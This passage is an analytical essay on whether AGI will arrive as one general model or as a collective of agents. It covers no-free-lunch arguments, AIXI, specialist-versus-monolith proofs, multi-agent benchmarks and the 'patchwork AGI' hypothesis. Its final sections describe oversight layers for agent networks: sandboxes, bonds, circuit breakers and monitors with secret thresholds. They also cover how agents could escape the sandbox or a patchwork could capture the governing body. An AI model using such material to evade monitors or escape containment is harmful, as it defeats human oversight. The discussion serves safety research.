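It is fairer to judge Drexler's report by its claims that could have turned out false. Of these, the prediction that people would automate AI research piece by piece has done best. Even in 2019, Drexler wrote that progress was exceeding his expectations, particularly in automating the search for network designs. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published an account in September of how it uses AI to speed up its AI research. That fits better with Drexler's picture, in which AI takes over research gradually and each gain helps with the next, than with one in which a single AI suddenly learns to do research.

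OpenAI's faster research also hasn't required an AI that rewrites itself. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler asks of self-improvement, "where is the self?" In OpenAI's case there is no obvious answer, since researchers and existing AI systems both contribute to the next model. Even so, according to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning of new dangers while the company was describing its faster research. Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

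Drexler was much less accurate about what kind of system would do the research. His examples from 2017 were search programs that each had one narrow use. When he reviewed the report after GPT-4, his most striking examples were language models that helped train other language models, for instance by generating training data.

Drexler was half right about the order of events. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, credits him in the newsletter *Import AI 441* with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. But general agents followed within a few years, and companies now compete to sell them. Drexler's claim that "AGI agents offer no compelling value" has therefore failed if it was a prediction about general-purpose agents.

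However, Drexler used "AGI agent" more narrowly, to mean a system that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. The agents that companies sell today mostly work on tasks that users give them, and their weights usually stay the same between releases. His separation of learning from doing has therefore held up fairly well, although many developers see a model's inability to learn during use as a defect and are trying to fix it.

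The central claim, that the pool of services can extend itself to any task, remains unproven. It depends on a service that can build the others. OpenAI uses AI to speed up AI research, but that doesn't show that a service can do all of the research. Today, when no service can do a job, people usually give a general model better instructions or tools, or wait for the next general model. They only sometimes train a new specialist model.

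## Must a single learner do worse than specialists?

Drexler's case against a single all-purpose AI was mostly about engineering and economics. Some researchers claim that mathematics rules out a learner that is good at everything, or at least guarantees that specialists will beat it. They usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, and there is also a newer proof specifically about AGI. Both results depend on assumptions that real tasks and networks probably don't satisfy.

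### What the theorem says

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result about search. An algorithm looks for a good option among a finite number of options, each of which has one of a finite number of scores. It learns an option's score only by trying it, and it never tries the same option twice. A "problem" is any possible way of assigning scores to the options. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem is:

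Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))), added up over every possible problem f

- a and b are any two algorithms.
- m is the number of options they have tried so far.
- Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that algorithm a has seen on problem f after m tries.
- c is any measure of performance based on those scores, such as the best score so far.
- δ is 1 if the two things in its brackets are equal and 0 if they aren't, so each side counts the problems on which an algorithm's performance is exactly k.

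For every level of performance, then, the two algorithms reach it on the same number of problems.

Four closed boxes may each contain a prize, so there are 16 possible arrangements. One algorithm opens the boxes from left to right, and another uses an elaborate rule to choose the next box based on what was in the last one. After opening two boxes, each algorithm has found at least one prize in 12 of the 16 arrangements. The elaborate rule doesn't help because, across all 16 arrangements, knowing what is in the open boxes doesn't help predict what is in the closed ones.

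The theorem is no reason to prefer either specialists or a general learner, because it applies equally to both. Across all possible problems, specialists also do no better than random search. This is still true of a thousand specialists behind a router, because the router and specialists together form a single algorithm.

### Real problems share structure

The theorem also gives every possible problem equal weight, and nobody faces every possible problem. Suppose that only five arrangements of the boxes occur: four with a single prize, each in a different box, and a fifth with prizes in the first two boxes. If all five are equally likely, the first box holds a prize in two cases out of five and the last box in only one, so some algorithms are now better than others.

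Igel and Toussaint show that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the options in any problem always produces another problem in the set. With four boxes, 31 of the 65,535 possible sets meet this condition, and the fraction shrinks extremely quickly as the number of options grows. Realistic sets of problems are especially unlikely to meet it. For example, an engineer expects a small change in a wing's shape to cause a limited change in drag, and randomly shuffling the drag values among all possible wings would destroy that pattern.

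However, structure helps only an algorithm that suits it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that showing real problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. For example, we might choose between learning methods by testing them on data they haven't seen. On average across all possible problems, picking the method that did worst on the test works as well as picking the one that did best. No scientist would pick the worst method, so scientists evidently assume something about the world that makes past success a guide to future success. Wolpert notes that nobody has managed to state this assumption formally.

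AGI depends on whether different tasks share enough structure to suit the same learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that they do in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Most possible datasets are random noise that no short program could reproduce, but real datasets tend to have simple patterns, and neural networks tend to be biased towards simple patterns. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks learned patterns that held for new data, although the images didn't resemble natural ones. In another, they found that GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and that even untrained language models with random weights did so to some extent.

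Wolpert had already answered an earlier version of this argument by pointing out that a preference for short programs is an assumption about which problems are likely. He is right, but this doesn't help specialists, because they also depend on patterns in the world continuing. The experiments are good evidence that one *kind* of network can learn many tasks, but weaker evidence that a single trained network can do all of them at once, since Goldblum and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset.

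Goldfeder and colleagues also make a simpler argument from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system with fewer tasks will do better. This argument works against a system that has to learn everything, provided the tasks have nothing in common. But AGI only has to cover roughly what people do, and skills such as reading are useful in thousands of jobs. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, but a system that specialises in human tasks can still be an AGI.

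### The best possible general learner

A different average over problems gives the opposite result. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI starts by treating every environment whose rules a computer could calculate as possible, and simpler ones as more likely. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries something unfamiliar whenever it expects the information to increase its long-run reward.

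On a particular set of tests, a more specialised learning method may outperform AIXI. Genewein and colleagues give the example of the standard way of training a large language model. But as the set of tests grows towards all computable tasks, AIXI eventually outperforms any more specialised method given the same data.

This guarantee follows from AIXI's definition as the agent that does best on this average, so it is less impressive than it sounds. AIXI is also impossible to build, since no program can compute what it would do. Programs can approximate it, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. In the original theory, AIXI considers only computable worlds, so it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. AIXI shows that a best general learner isn't a contradiction, but not whether one practical network would beat ten practical specialists.

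### The Average Trap

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue that specialists win on realistic tasks too. They compare one undivided model with a router and a set of specialists, and offer two proofs that depend on three main assumptions:

- Each task has one best setting of the model's weights (first proof).
- The single model has to learn the whole space of possible inputs, while each specialist learns only its own part (second proof).
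- The router almost always picks the right specialist (second proof).

They call the first result the Average Trap. Several tasks share one model, which has to settle on the weights that give the lowest average loss, where loss is a measure of error. Compared with a separate specialist for each task, the shared model has an extra loss of approximately:

Σ (α_k/2) × ‖θ_mono − θ_k*‖², with each squared distance weighted by the task's curvature

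- α_k is the share of the work that consists of task k.
- θ_k* is the best setting of the weights for task k.
- θ_mono is the shared model's compromise.
- A task's curvature is how sharply its loss rises as the weights move away from its best setting.

Take a model with a single weight, θ, and two equally common tasks. Task A is best at θ = 0 and has a curvature of 1, so its extra loss is ½θ². Task B is best at θ = 1 and has a curvature of 9, so its extra loss is (9/2)(θ − 1)². The average of the two is:

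¼θ² + (9/4)(θ − 1)²

The total extra loss is lowest at θ = 0.9, where it equals 0.2025 + 0.0225 = 0.225. This weight is closer to task B's optimum because task B's loss rises more steeply, and task A accounts for 90% of the extra loss. Two specialists, one with its weight at 0 for task A and the other with its weight at 1 for task B, would have no extra loss.

If the model has a second weight, task A can use only the first and task B only the second. With the weights at (0, 1), the model does as well as it can on both tasks, so the extra loss is zero. It is still one model, and it only has to identify the task from the input.

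The proof excludes this case by assuming that, near a task's best setting, any change to the weights worsens performance on that task. In the two-weight model, task A doesn't depend on the second weight, so it has a line of equally good settings. Task B has another line, and the two cross at (0, 1). A network with billions of weights probably also has many equally good settings for each task. The paper's second proof assumes a model big enough to fit all of its training data perfectly, and such a model has no extra loss on that data.

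Liao and colleagues reply that real networks can have the penalty without such neat loss curves, as long as different tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions. That is true, but the size of the penalty then depends on how often tasks conflict and how much spare capacity the network has. They accept that the penalty shrinks when tasks overlap. By their formula, if the tasks shared 80% of their structure, the penalty in the example would fall from 0.225 to 0.045.

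They also expect the penalty to be mild for a few related tasks and to grow as the range of tasks approaches that of AGI. This is plausible for a model of fixed size, but developers can make the model bigger as they add tasks. The analysis also assumes plenty of data for every task, but a general model should benefit most from transfer when some tasks have little data.

### How much data the specialists need

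The second proof is about dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an input can vary. Covering a line with points a tenth of its length apart takes about 10 points. A square takes about 100, and a ten-dimensional cube takes about 10 billion.

Liao and colleagues picture each task as a thin region inside a much larger space, like a road across a country. A specialist has to learn only its own road, but they assume that the single model has to learn the whole country. Leaving out constant factors, they get:

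specialists' error ÷ single model's error ≈ K × N^(1/D − 1/d)

Here K is the number of specialists, N is the total number of training examples, D is the dimension of the whole space, and d is the dimension of the most complex single task. With K = 10, D = 100 and d = 10, the exponent is 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09.

| Training examples | Specialists' error ÷ single model's error |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.9 |
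| 1 billion | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.83 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.45 |

A ratio below 1 means that the specialists do better. Even by the paper's own formula, that takes about 130 billion examples in this case, so the single model does better with less data.

The exact crossing point isn't very meaningful, though. The ten specialists share the training examples, and the formula omits the resulting factor of about 1.26. With that factor included, they are still slightly behind at a trillion examples. But the formula also adds up the specialists' errors, although each request goes to only one specialist. If we average the errors instead, the specialists do better even with a million examples.

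The assumption about the whole space matters much more than either detail. Under the paper's formula, a single model with D = 100 needs 2^100 (about 10^30) times as much data to halve its error, while a specialist with d = 10 needs only about 1,000 times as much. This is why the paper calls the specialists' advantage exponential.

Real networks seem to do much better than this. CIFAR-10, a standard test of image recognition, has 50,000 small training photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. If a network had to learn the whole space of possible images, halving its error would take 2^3,072 times as many photographs, a number with 925 digits. Yet ordinary networks trained on just those 50,000 learn to classify new photographs well.

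If tasks are far enough apart, a single learner can do about as well as specialists by copying the answer to the most similar example it has seen. That example will come from the same task, so the learner's accuracy depends on the dimension of that task's inputs rather than that of the whole input space. The learner also doesn't need a router to assign questions to specialists. If the tasks are too close together for this to work, they will also be harder for a router to distinguish.

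The ratio does not include routing errors, which Liao and colleagues estimate separately. When the router is a neural network, their bound on how often it picks the wrong specialist grows with the square root of K, the number of specialists. Going from 10 specialists to 1,000 makes the bound ten times as high, unless the router gets 100 times as many training examples. Routing errors also do more harm when the specialists are narrower, because the wrong specialist is then worse at the task.

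They conclude that there is a best number of specialists, large enough for each to specialise properly but small enough to route between them. The formula alone doesn't imply this, though it seems sensible. Both the specialists' error and the routing error grow with K, so adding specialists helps only if it also makes each one's task simpler.

### A network that learns its own routing

Even if dividing the work is better, the division can happen inside one model, as it does in a mixture of experts.

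Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* that a mixture of experts can work when tasks conflict. Their data fall into several unlabeled clusters. In each cluster, the right answer depends partly on a feature that matters only there and partly on a feature all the clusters share. The shared feature raises the answer in some clusters and lowers it in others, so its effects cancel out overall. A plain network, which processes all the data together, receives contradictory signals and fails to discover the clusters.

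The mixture of experts succeeds, in four stages:

1. The experts start with random weights, so some happen to become slightly better at one cluster than at others.
2. The router learns from these small differences and begins sending each cluster to the experts that suit it.
3. The experts start again from random weights, and this time each learns the features of the clusters it receives.
4. A last round of training fits the experts' final outputs to the right answers.

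Nobody tells the model that the clusters exist or which expert should handle each one. The setup is artificial, with tiny experts, random inputs and a training procedure that developers wouldn't normally use. But the result is a clear counterexample to the claim that one model has to compromise between conflicting tasks. It also supports part of Liao and colleagues' case, because the undivided network fails.

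Liao and colleagues discuss mixtures of experts as one of three alternative views. They agree that the idea is similar to theirs, say that its success supports their theory, and place it in the same category as their router with specialists. But they point out that the experts in a mixture are parts of one network and work within a single pass through it, while agents can have entirely separate weights, reason over many steps, use tools, and pass work to one another in more complicated arrangements.

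Neither of the proofs above relies on these differences. If a mixture of experts can have the same advantage as a router with separate specialists, the proofs support dividing up the work inside a model, but they don't show that AGI needs more than one model.

Another view is that scaling up a single model will be enough. Liao and colleagues accept that scaling works, but say that each improvement costs more than the last and that no single model leads on every benchmark. Both points are weak evidence for specialists. Developers train specialists by much the same methods, so scaling them may bring diminishing returns too. Rival companies' models can also lead on different benchmarks even if nothing prevents one model from leading on all of them.

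The third objection is that teams of agents often fail in practice. Liao and colleagues blame poor design, such as long chains in which each agent passes its mistakes to the next, and recommend adding agents that check the work or vote on it before an important decision. They extend their result from simple routing to networks of agents, but only if the network is designed so that errors don't grow out of control as they spread. So we can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular team will beat a single model until somebody has measured how that team's errors spread.

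## Do tools, routers and teams of agents make AGI a collective?

Most AI products already rely on a general model that does most of the work but also calls tools, passes some requests to other models, and hands parts of large jobs to other agents. Whether this makes the product a collective depends on which sense of "one system" we use. Researchers have started to measure whether it makes the product better, which is a separate question.

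### What is inside current products

The simplest case is a general model with tools, such as a calculator, which is still one model and one agent. But the tools and their descriptions matter a lot. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an agent that tried a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, without being retrained.

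OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a "unified system". The term mostly described what the user saw, since a router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. GPT-5 was one product with one owner, but it contained more than one model. It was arguably one agent, because both models had access to the same conversation and served the same user. OpenAI said it planned to merge the two models' abilities into a single model later, so it doesn't seem to have considered the router essential.

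A company can also route requests for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* explains that separate classifiers look for possible misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When one triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5 and handles the rest of the chat, and the product tells the user about the switch. Someone who tested "Fable 5" on biology in this product could therefore be grading Opus 4.8.

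Anthropic's Research feature goes further and uses a team of agents. A lead agent plans the research, saves its plan, and creates several subagents that search the web at the same time. Each subagent reports back, and the lead agent either creates more subagents or writes the answer. A separate agent then adds the citations. In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

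Other teams consist entirely of copies of one model. Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* how Anthropic had 1,000 agents running an early version of that model work together on one mathematical proof.

| | One model? | One product? | One agent? | One owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, though other firms may own the tools |
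| GPT-5 with its router | No | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback | No | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Anthropic's Research feature | No | Yes | Yes if we count goals, no if we count memories | Yes |
| 1,000 copies working on a proof | Yes | It was a research project | Yes if we count goals, no if we count memories | Yes |
| Agents from many firms trading services online | No | No | Usually not | No |

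Only the last row is clearly a collective in every sense. In the other rows, one company controls the models and decides how they work together.

### Single agents and teams on the same budget

A fair comparison between one agent and a team has to control how much computing each of them uses. Otherwise, a team might win only because it does more work. Kim and colleagues tried to do this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave every setup the same prompts and tools, and the same budget of reasoning tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

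- In an *independent* team, the agents work alone, and a last step joins their answers together without checking them.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents discuss the problem in rounds until they agree.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its members can also talk to one another.

The table shows how two kinds of team did relative to a single agent. For example, +81% in the first row means the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

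| Tasks | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent at web research (+9%) and office work (+6%). Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average effect was −0.3%. The two software rows are the least reliable, because each setup attempted only 20 problems.

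Kim and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why the results differed so much. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news and regulatory developments, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effects on its operations. These jobs hardly depend on one another, so an orchestrator could combine the results at the end. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, but only the crafting agent was necessary, and the others used up the budget on messages.

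#### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb, which is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45%. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is roughly proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × s

Here s is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when s = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

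The idea makes sense because a good agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to fix, while coordination still takes as much work. The rule also matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and software benchmark. But the exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is uncertain too, because all 260 results come from only six benchmarks. After adjusting for this, Kim and colleagues could describe the pattern only as suggestive. Office work is an exception, since decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%.

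They also report that independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, so teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Their figure of 17.2 times for error amplification is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks.

#### Were the budgets really equal?

The budgets were probably not quite equal. Centralised teams and single agents succeeded about equally often (46.3% and 46.6%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The teams must have used more tokens in total, perhaps because their messages didn't count towards the reasoning budget. If anything, the comparison slightly favoured the teams.

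The budgets were also small, at about 4,800 tokens per attempt. If four agents share that equally, each has 1,200 tokens, or a little under 1,000 words, to reason about its part of the job. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents' reasoning becomes too thin in teams of more than three or four, but this is partly because of the budget they chose. People usually use teams of agents because they are willing to spend more.

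### Teams that spend more

In an Anthropic comparison that did not give both sides an equal budget, a team of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 on the company's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the team divided up the search and succeeded.

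Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Kim and colleagues' study included similar web research tasks, on which centralised teams gained almost nothing when the budget was fixed. Much of the 90.2% improvement is therefore probably due to extra computing.

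But a single agent can't always make good use of extra tokens. The lead agent in Anthropic's system could hold about 200,000 tokens in working memory before the system cut some off. Suppose a question requires reading a million tokens of web pages. A single agent would lose most of what it had read, whereas ten subagents could each read 100,000 tokens and return a page of notes. The team can then answer a question that one agent with the same memory can't, even with no limit on the tokens either can use.

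The better comparison depends on the purpose. Comparing at an equal budget is the right way to test whether dividing the work is useful in itself. A customer who needs the list of board members has to know only whether the list is worth the price.

Dividing the work also takes skill. Anthropic's early agents sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. When a lead agent gave the vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic had to teach the lead agent to give each subagent a goal, an answer format and clear limits.

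### Computer-checked proofs

The most impressive work by teams of agents so far is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete proof checked by a computer. Dozens of agents running an internal model wrote it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

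Two months later, the team of 1,000 agents did the job again in 30 hours. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* that one agent led the other 999 and that no human directed them. The agents used general tools and shared a database.

This was about nine times as fast, but we can't credit the whole improvement to the larger team, because Anthropic also used a different model and different tools. The larger team may not have been more efficient either. If the September team averaged 50 agents, it used at most 13,200 agent-hours, compared with up to 30,000 in November. Nobody has published a comparison with a single agent. One agent would need almost three and a half years to work 30,000 hours, so the team saved time, but we don't know whether the team could prove anything that a single agent couldn't, given enough time.

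Formal proofs suit teams of agents unusually well. An intermediate theorem is an exact statement, so one agent can prove it without knowing the others' progress. Lean also rejects any proof that contains a mistake, which stops errors from spreading through the team. Liao and colleagues' theory requires that errors not spread through a network of agents, and most kinds of work don't provide a check that prevents this.

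The database probably helps as well. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, n:

turns ≈ 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent took about seven turns on average. The formula predicts 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. Kim and colleagues suspected that this growth might create fundamental barriers for very large teams. But agents that share a database can look up the one theorem they need instead of exchanging messages with every other agent. The Fermat team shows that 1,000 agents can work together when the task allows it.

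### Where teams help and where they hurt

Teams of agents do well when a job has parts that don't depend on one another, such as searching a hundred companies' websites, when it involves more material than one agent can hold in memory, or when each part is easy to check. They do badly when every step depends on the last one, as in crafting an item in Minecraft, or when all the agents need to know everything.

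Programming falls in between. In 2025, Anthropic thought that most coding tasks had too few independent parts to divide among a team of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. In larger teams, coordination took more tokens. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, so eight agents weren't necessarily the cheapest team, and tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the application.

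According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They have trouble working with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear order of rank. The successful teams described above all have a boss or a common task, so they are weak evidence that a loose network of independent agents would do equally well.

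### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a loose network of this kind, a patchwork. Like Drexler's pool of AI services, it would have general ability only as a whole, but nobody would have to design it, and people might not notice that it had arrived.

The argument that AGI will be a collective is partly about cost. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for routers that choose among them. Even if the best models become cheaper, specialists may still cost slightly less. Over time, this would lead to an economy of agents in which people mostly direct and check the work.

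This is a good reason to expect many agents, but not to expect that they can do more together than the best one can alone. A company might give its simple emails to a cheap model that is worse than the expensive one at everything. That saves money but adds no new ability. Patchwork AGI requires agents that can each do something the others can't.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate complementary skills with a financial report:

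1. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines everything into a report.

No single agent in the example can do the whole job, but only because each has different tools, and a developer could give all of those tools to one general agent. Kim and colleagues did roughly that in their financial tasks, and the single agent got about a third of the tasks right. Their teams did much better. This supports the idea that financial work is easy to divide, but not that the agents need different skills, since the agents in a team usually ran on the same model with the same tools.

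Kim and colleagues also tried mixing different models on the web research tasks. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. These were all general models, so specialists might still complement one another better.

#### Protocols and orchestrators

Agents can use one another's skills only if they can find and understand one another. Two shared standards make this easier. The Model Context Protocol gives AI systems a common way to connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers communicate. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that uses Agent2Agent. Each agent on it publishes a card listing its maker and abilities, so other agents can discover it without a central list.

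Tomašev and colleagues think that such standards may matter as much as the agents' individual skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and patchwork AGI will come later. If the cost falls almost to zero, the network could grow faster than people can build safeguards for it. A new orchestrator that divided up tasks much better could also make the network suddenly more capable, even if the agents didn't improve.

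In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) similarly argues that language models are stores of patterns and would need another layer to pick out the relevant patterns, check the reasoning, remember earlier commitments and decide when an answer is good enough. If this is right, better coordination could help more than a better model.

The experiments so far suggest instead that a strong orchestrator can't do much with weak subagents. In Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, strong subagents with a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents with a strong one, for all three companies' models. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Both results are from 2025 models on a few kinds of task.

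#### Agents can now do longer tasks

Part of the case for a patchwork was that individual agents failed at long tasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* says that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. A model with a three-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

This is out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it takes about 11 months to go from three hours to 27, so a task that needed a team a year ago may now need only one agent.

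The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the model still fails half the time at that length. The models METR tested did worse at tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

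A network can pass a task to whichever agent has the right skill, but this may not help with tasks that need good judgement if every agent lacks it. The patchwork hypothesis is most convincing when different agents have different gaps, and single agents can now complete long tasks, which removes one of the gaps that a team could most easily fill.

### How would anyone notice?

Evaluators can test a single AGI, but it may not be obvious when a network of agents has become one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new partnerships lead to new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for a stable, closely connected group that might be acting as an "intelligence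 core".

The requirement that no member can do the task alone is hard to check. Anthropic's single agent failed to list the board members, but it might have succeeded with four times as many tokens and a better way to take notes. An evaluator who didn't try this could mistake the effect of a larger budget for collective intelligence. The test therefore needs a controlled comparison like the one Kim and colleagues made, repeated for a network whose membership constantly changes.

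A network of AI agents might also hire people for specialised tasks or physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. Without this condition, almost any group of agents would qualify, because it could ask people for help with whatever it couldn't do.

### Four layers of safeguards

Making each agent safe might not make the network safe, since well-behaved agents can still produce bad results together. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore proposes four layers of protection.

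**Market design** sets the rules under which agents deal with one another. Agents would trade inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment where overseers control everything that enters or leaves. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before a high-stakes task, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for harm they cause to others. For instance, an agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95% redundant to a shared database, because this makes searches worse for everyone. Circuit breakers like those on a stock exchange would slow or stop activity that became dangerously fast.

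Under **baseline agent safety**, an agent can enter only if it resists manipulation, keeps records that people can audit, and stops when an authorised overseer tells it to. The system also has to track everything the agent delegates, because stopping one agent isn't enough if it has already given work to others.

**Monitoring and oversight** is supposed to catch problems the rules don't prevent. Independent human overseers would watch for collusion and sudden jumps in ability. They would need software to help them because agents interact too quickly for people to follow. Some of the thresholds that trigger an investigation would be secret so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them.

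**Regulation** comes from outside the market. It includes liability, insurance, limits on how much power one group of agents can accumulate, and agreements between countries.

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one layer to be enough, and they note that the layers need to fail in different ways. Suppose each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten. If the failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If the layers tend to miss the same events, as many as one in ten could get through. Some of the proposed monitors and judges are AI systems themselves, so using the same model for them as for the agents would weaken the scheme.

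A more serious difficulty is getting the agents into the sandbox. They are valuable because they can act in the real world, but any way of doing so also gives them a way out of the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and suggest starting with narrow markets that people can control. But they worry most about a patchwork AGI that arises without a plan, probably on the open internet, where nobody can collect bonds or set fees. The proposal also needs a central body to run the identity system and the circuit breakers, and a powerful company, or the patchwork itself, could take that body over.

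### When the agents are copies of one model

The main objection to calling any of this a collective is that the agents may all be the same model. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had one set of weights, one owner and one goal, and used a shared database as part of their memory. It is hard to say what else they would need to count as one system. *Distributional AGI Safety* itself says that agents may be copies of a single model, and counts this as an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims.

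Large numbers of agents can also be less impressive than they sound. Holos is meant to host millions of agents, but it stores them as written profiles, such as one for a privacy-minded senior analyst who visualises financial reports, and turns a profile into a working agent only when a task arrives. Every agent starts from the same template and is then assigned one of several language models and a set of tools. Most of the agents are therefore only stored role descriptions, and many would run on the same model weights.

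Copies can still differ usefully in their tools, documents and conversation histories. But they start with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, so using a thousand copies helps more with saving time than with filling gaps in what each one knows.

Tomašev and colleagues' best reply draws on the theory of group agency developed by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A group such as a corporation can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. In a standard kind of example, three agents vote on whether to approve a loan, and the bank's policy requires both a verified income and enough collateral.

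| | Is the income verified? | Is there enough collateral? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on each condition and then apply the policy, the group approves the loan, although two of its three members would reject it. To predict the decision, we have to know how the group combines its members' views, not only what most of them think of the loan. This can happen even if the three agents are copies of one model that have read different documents.

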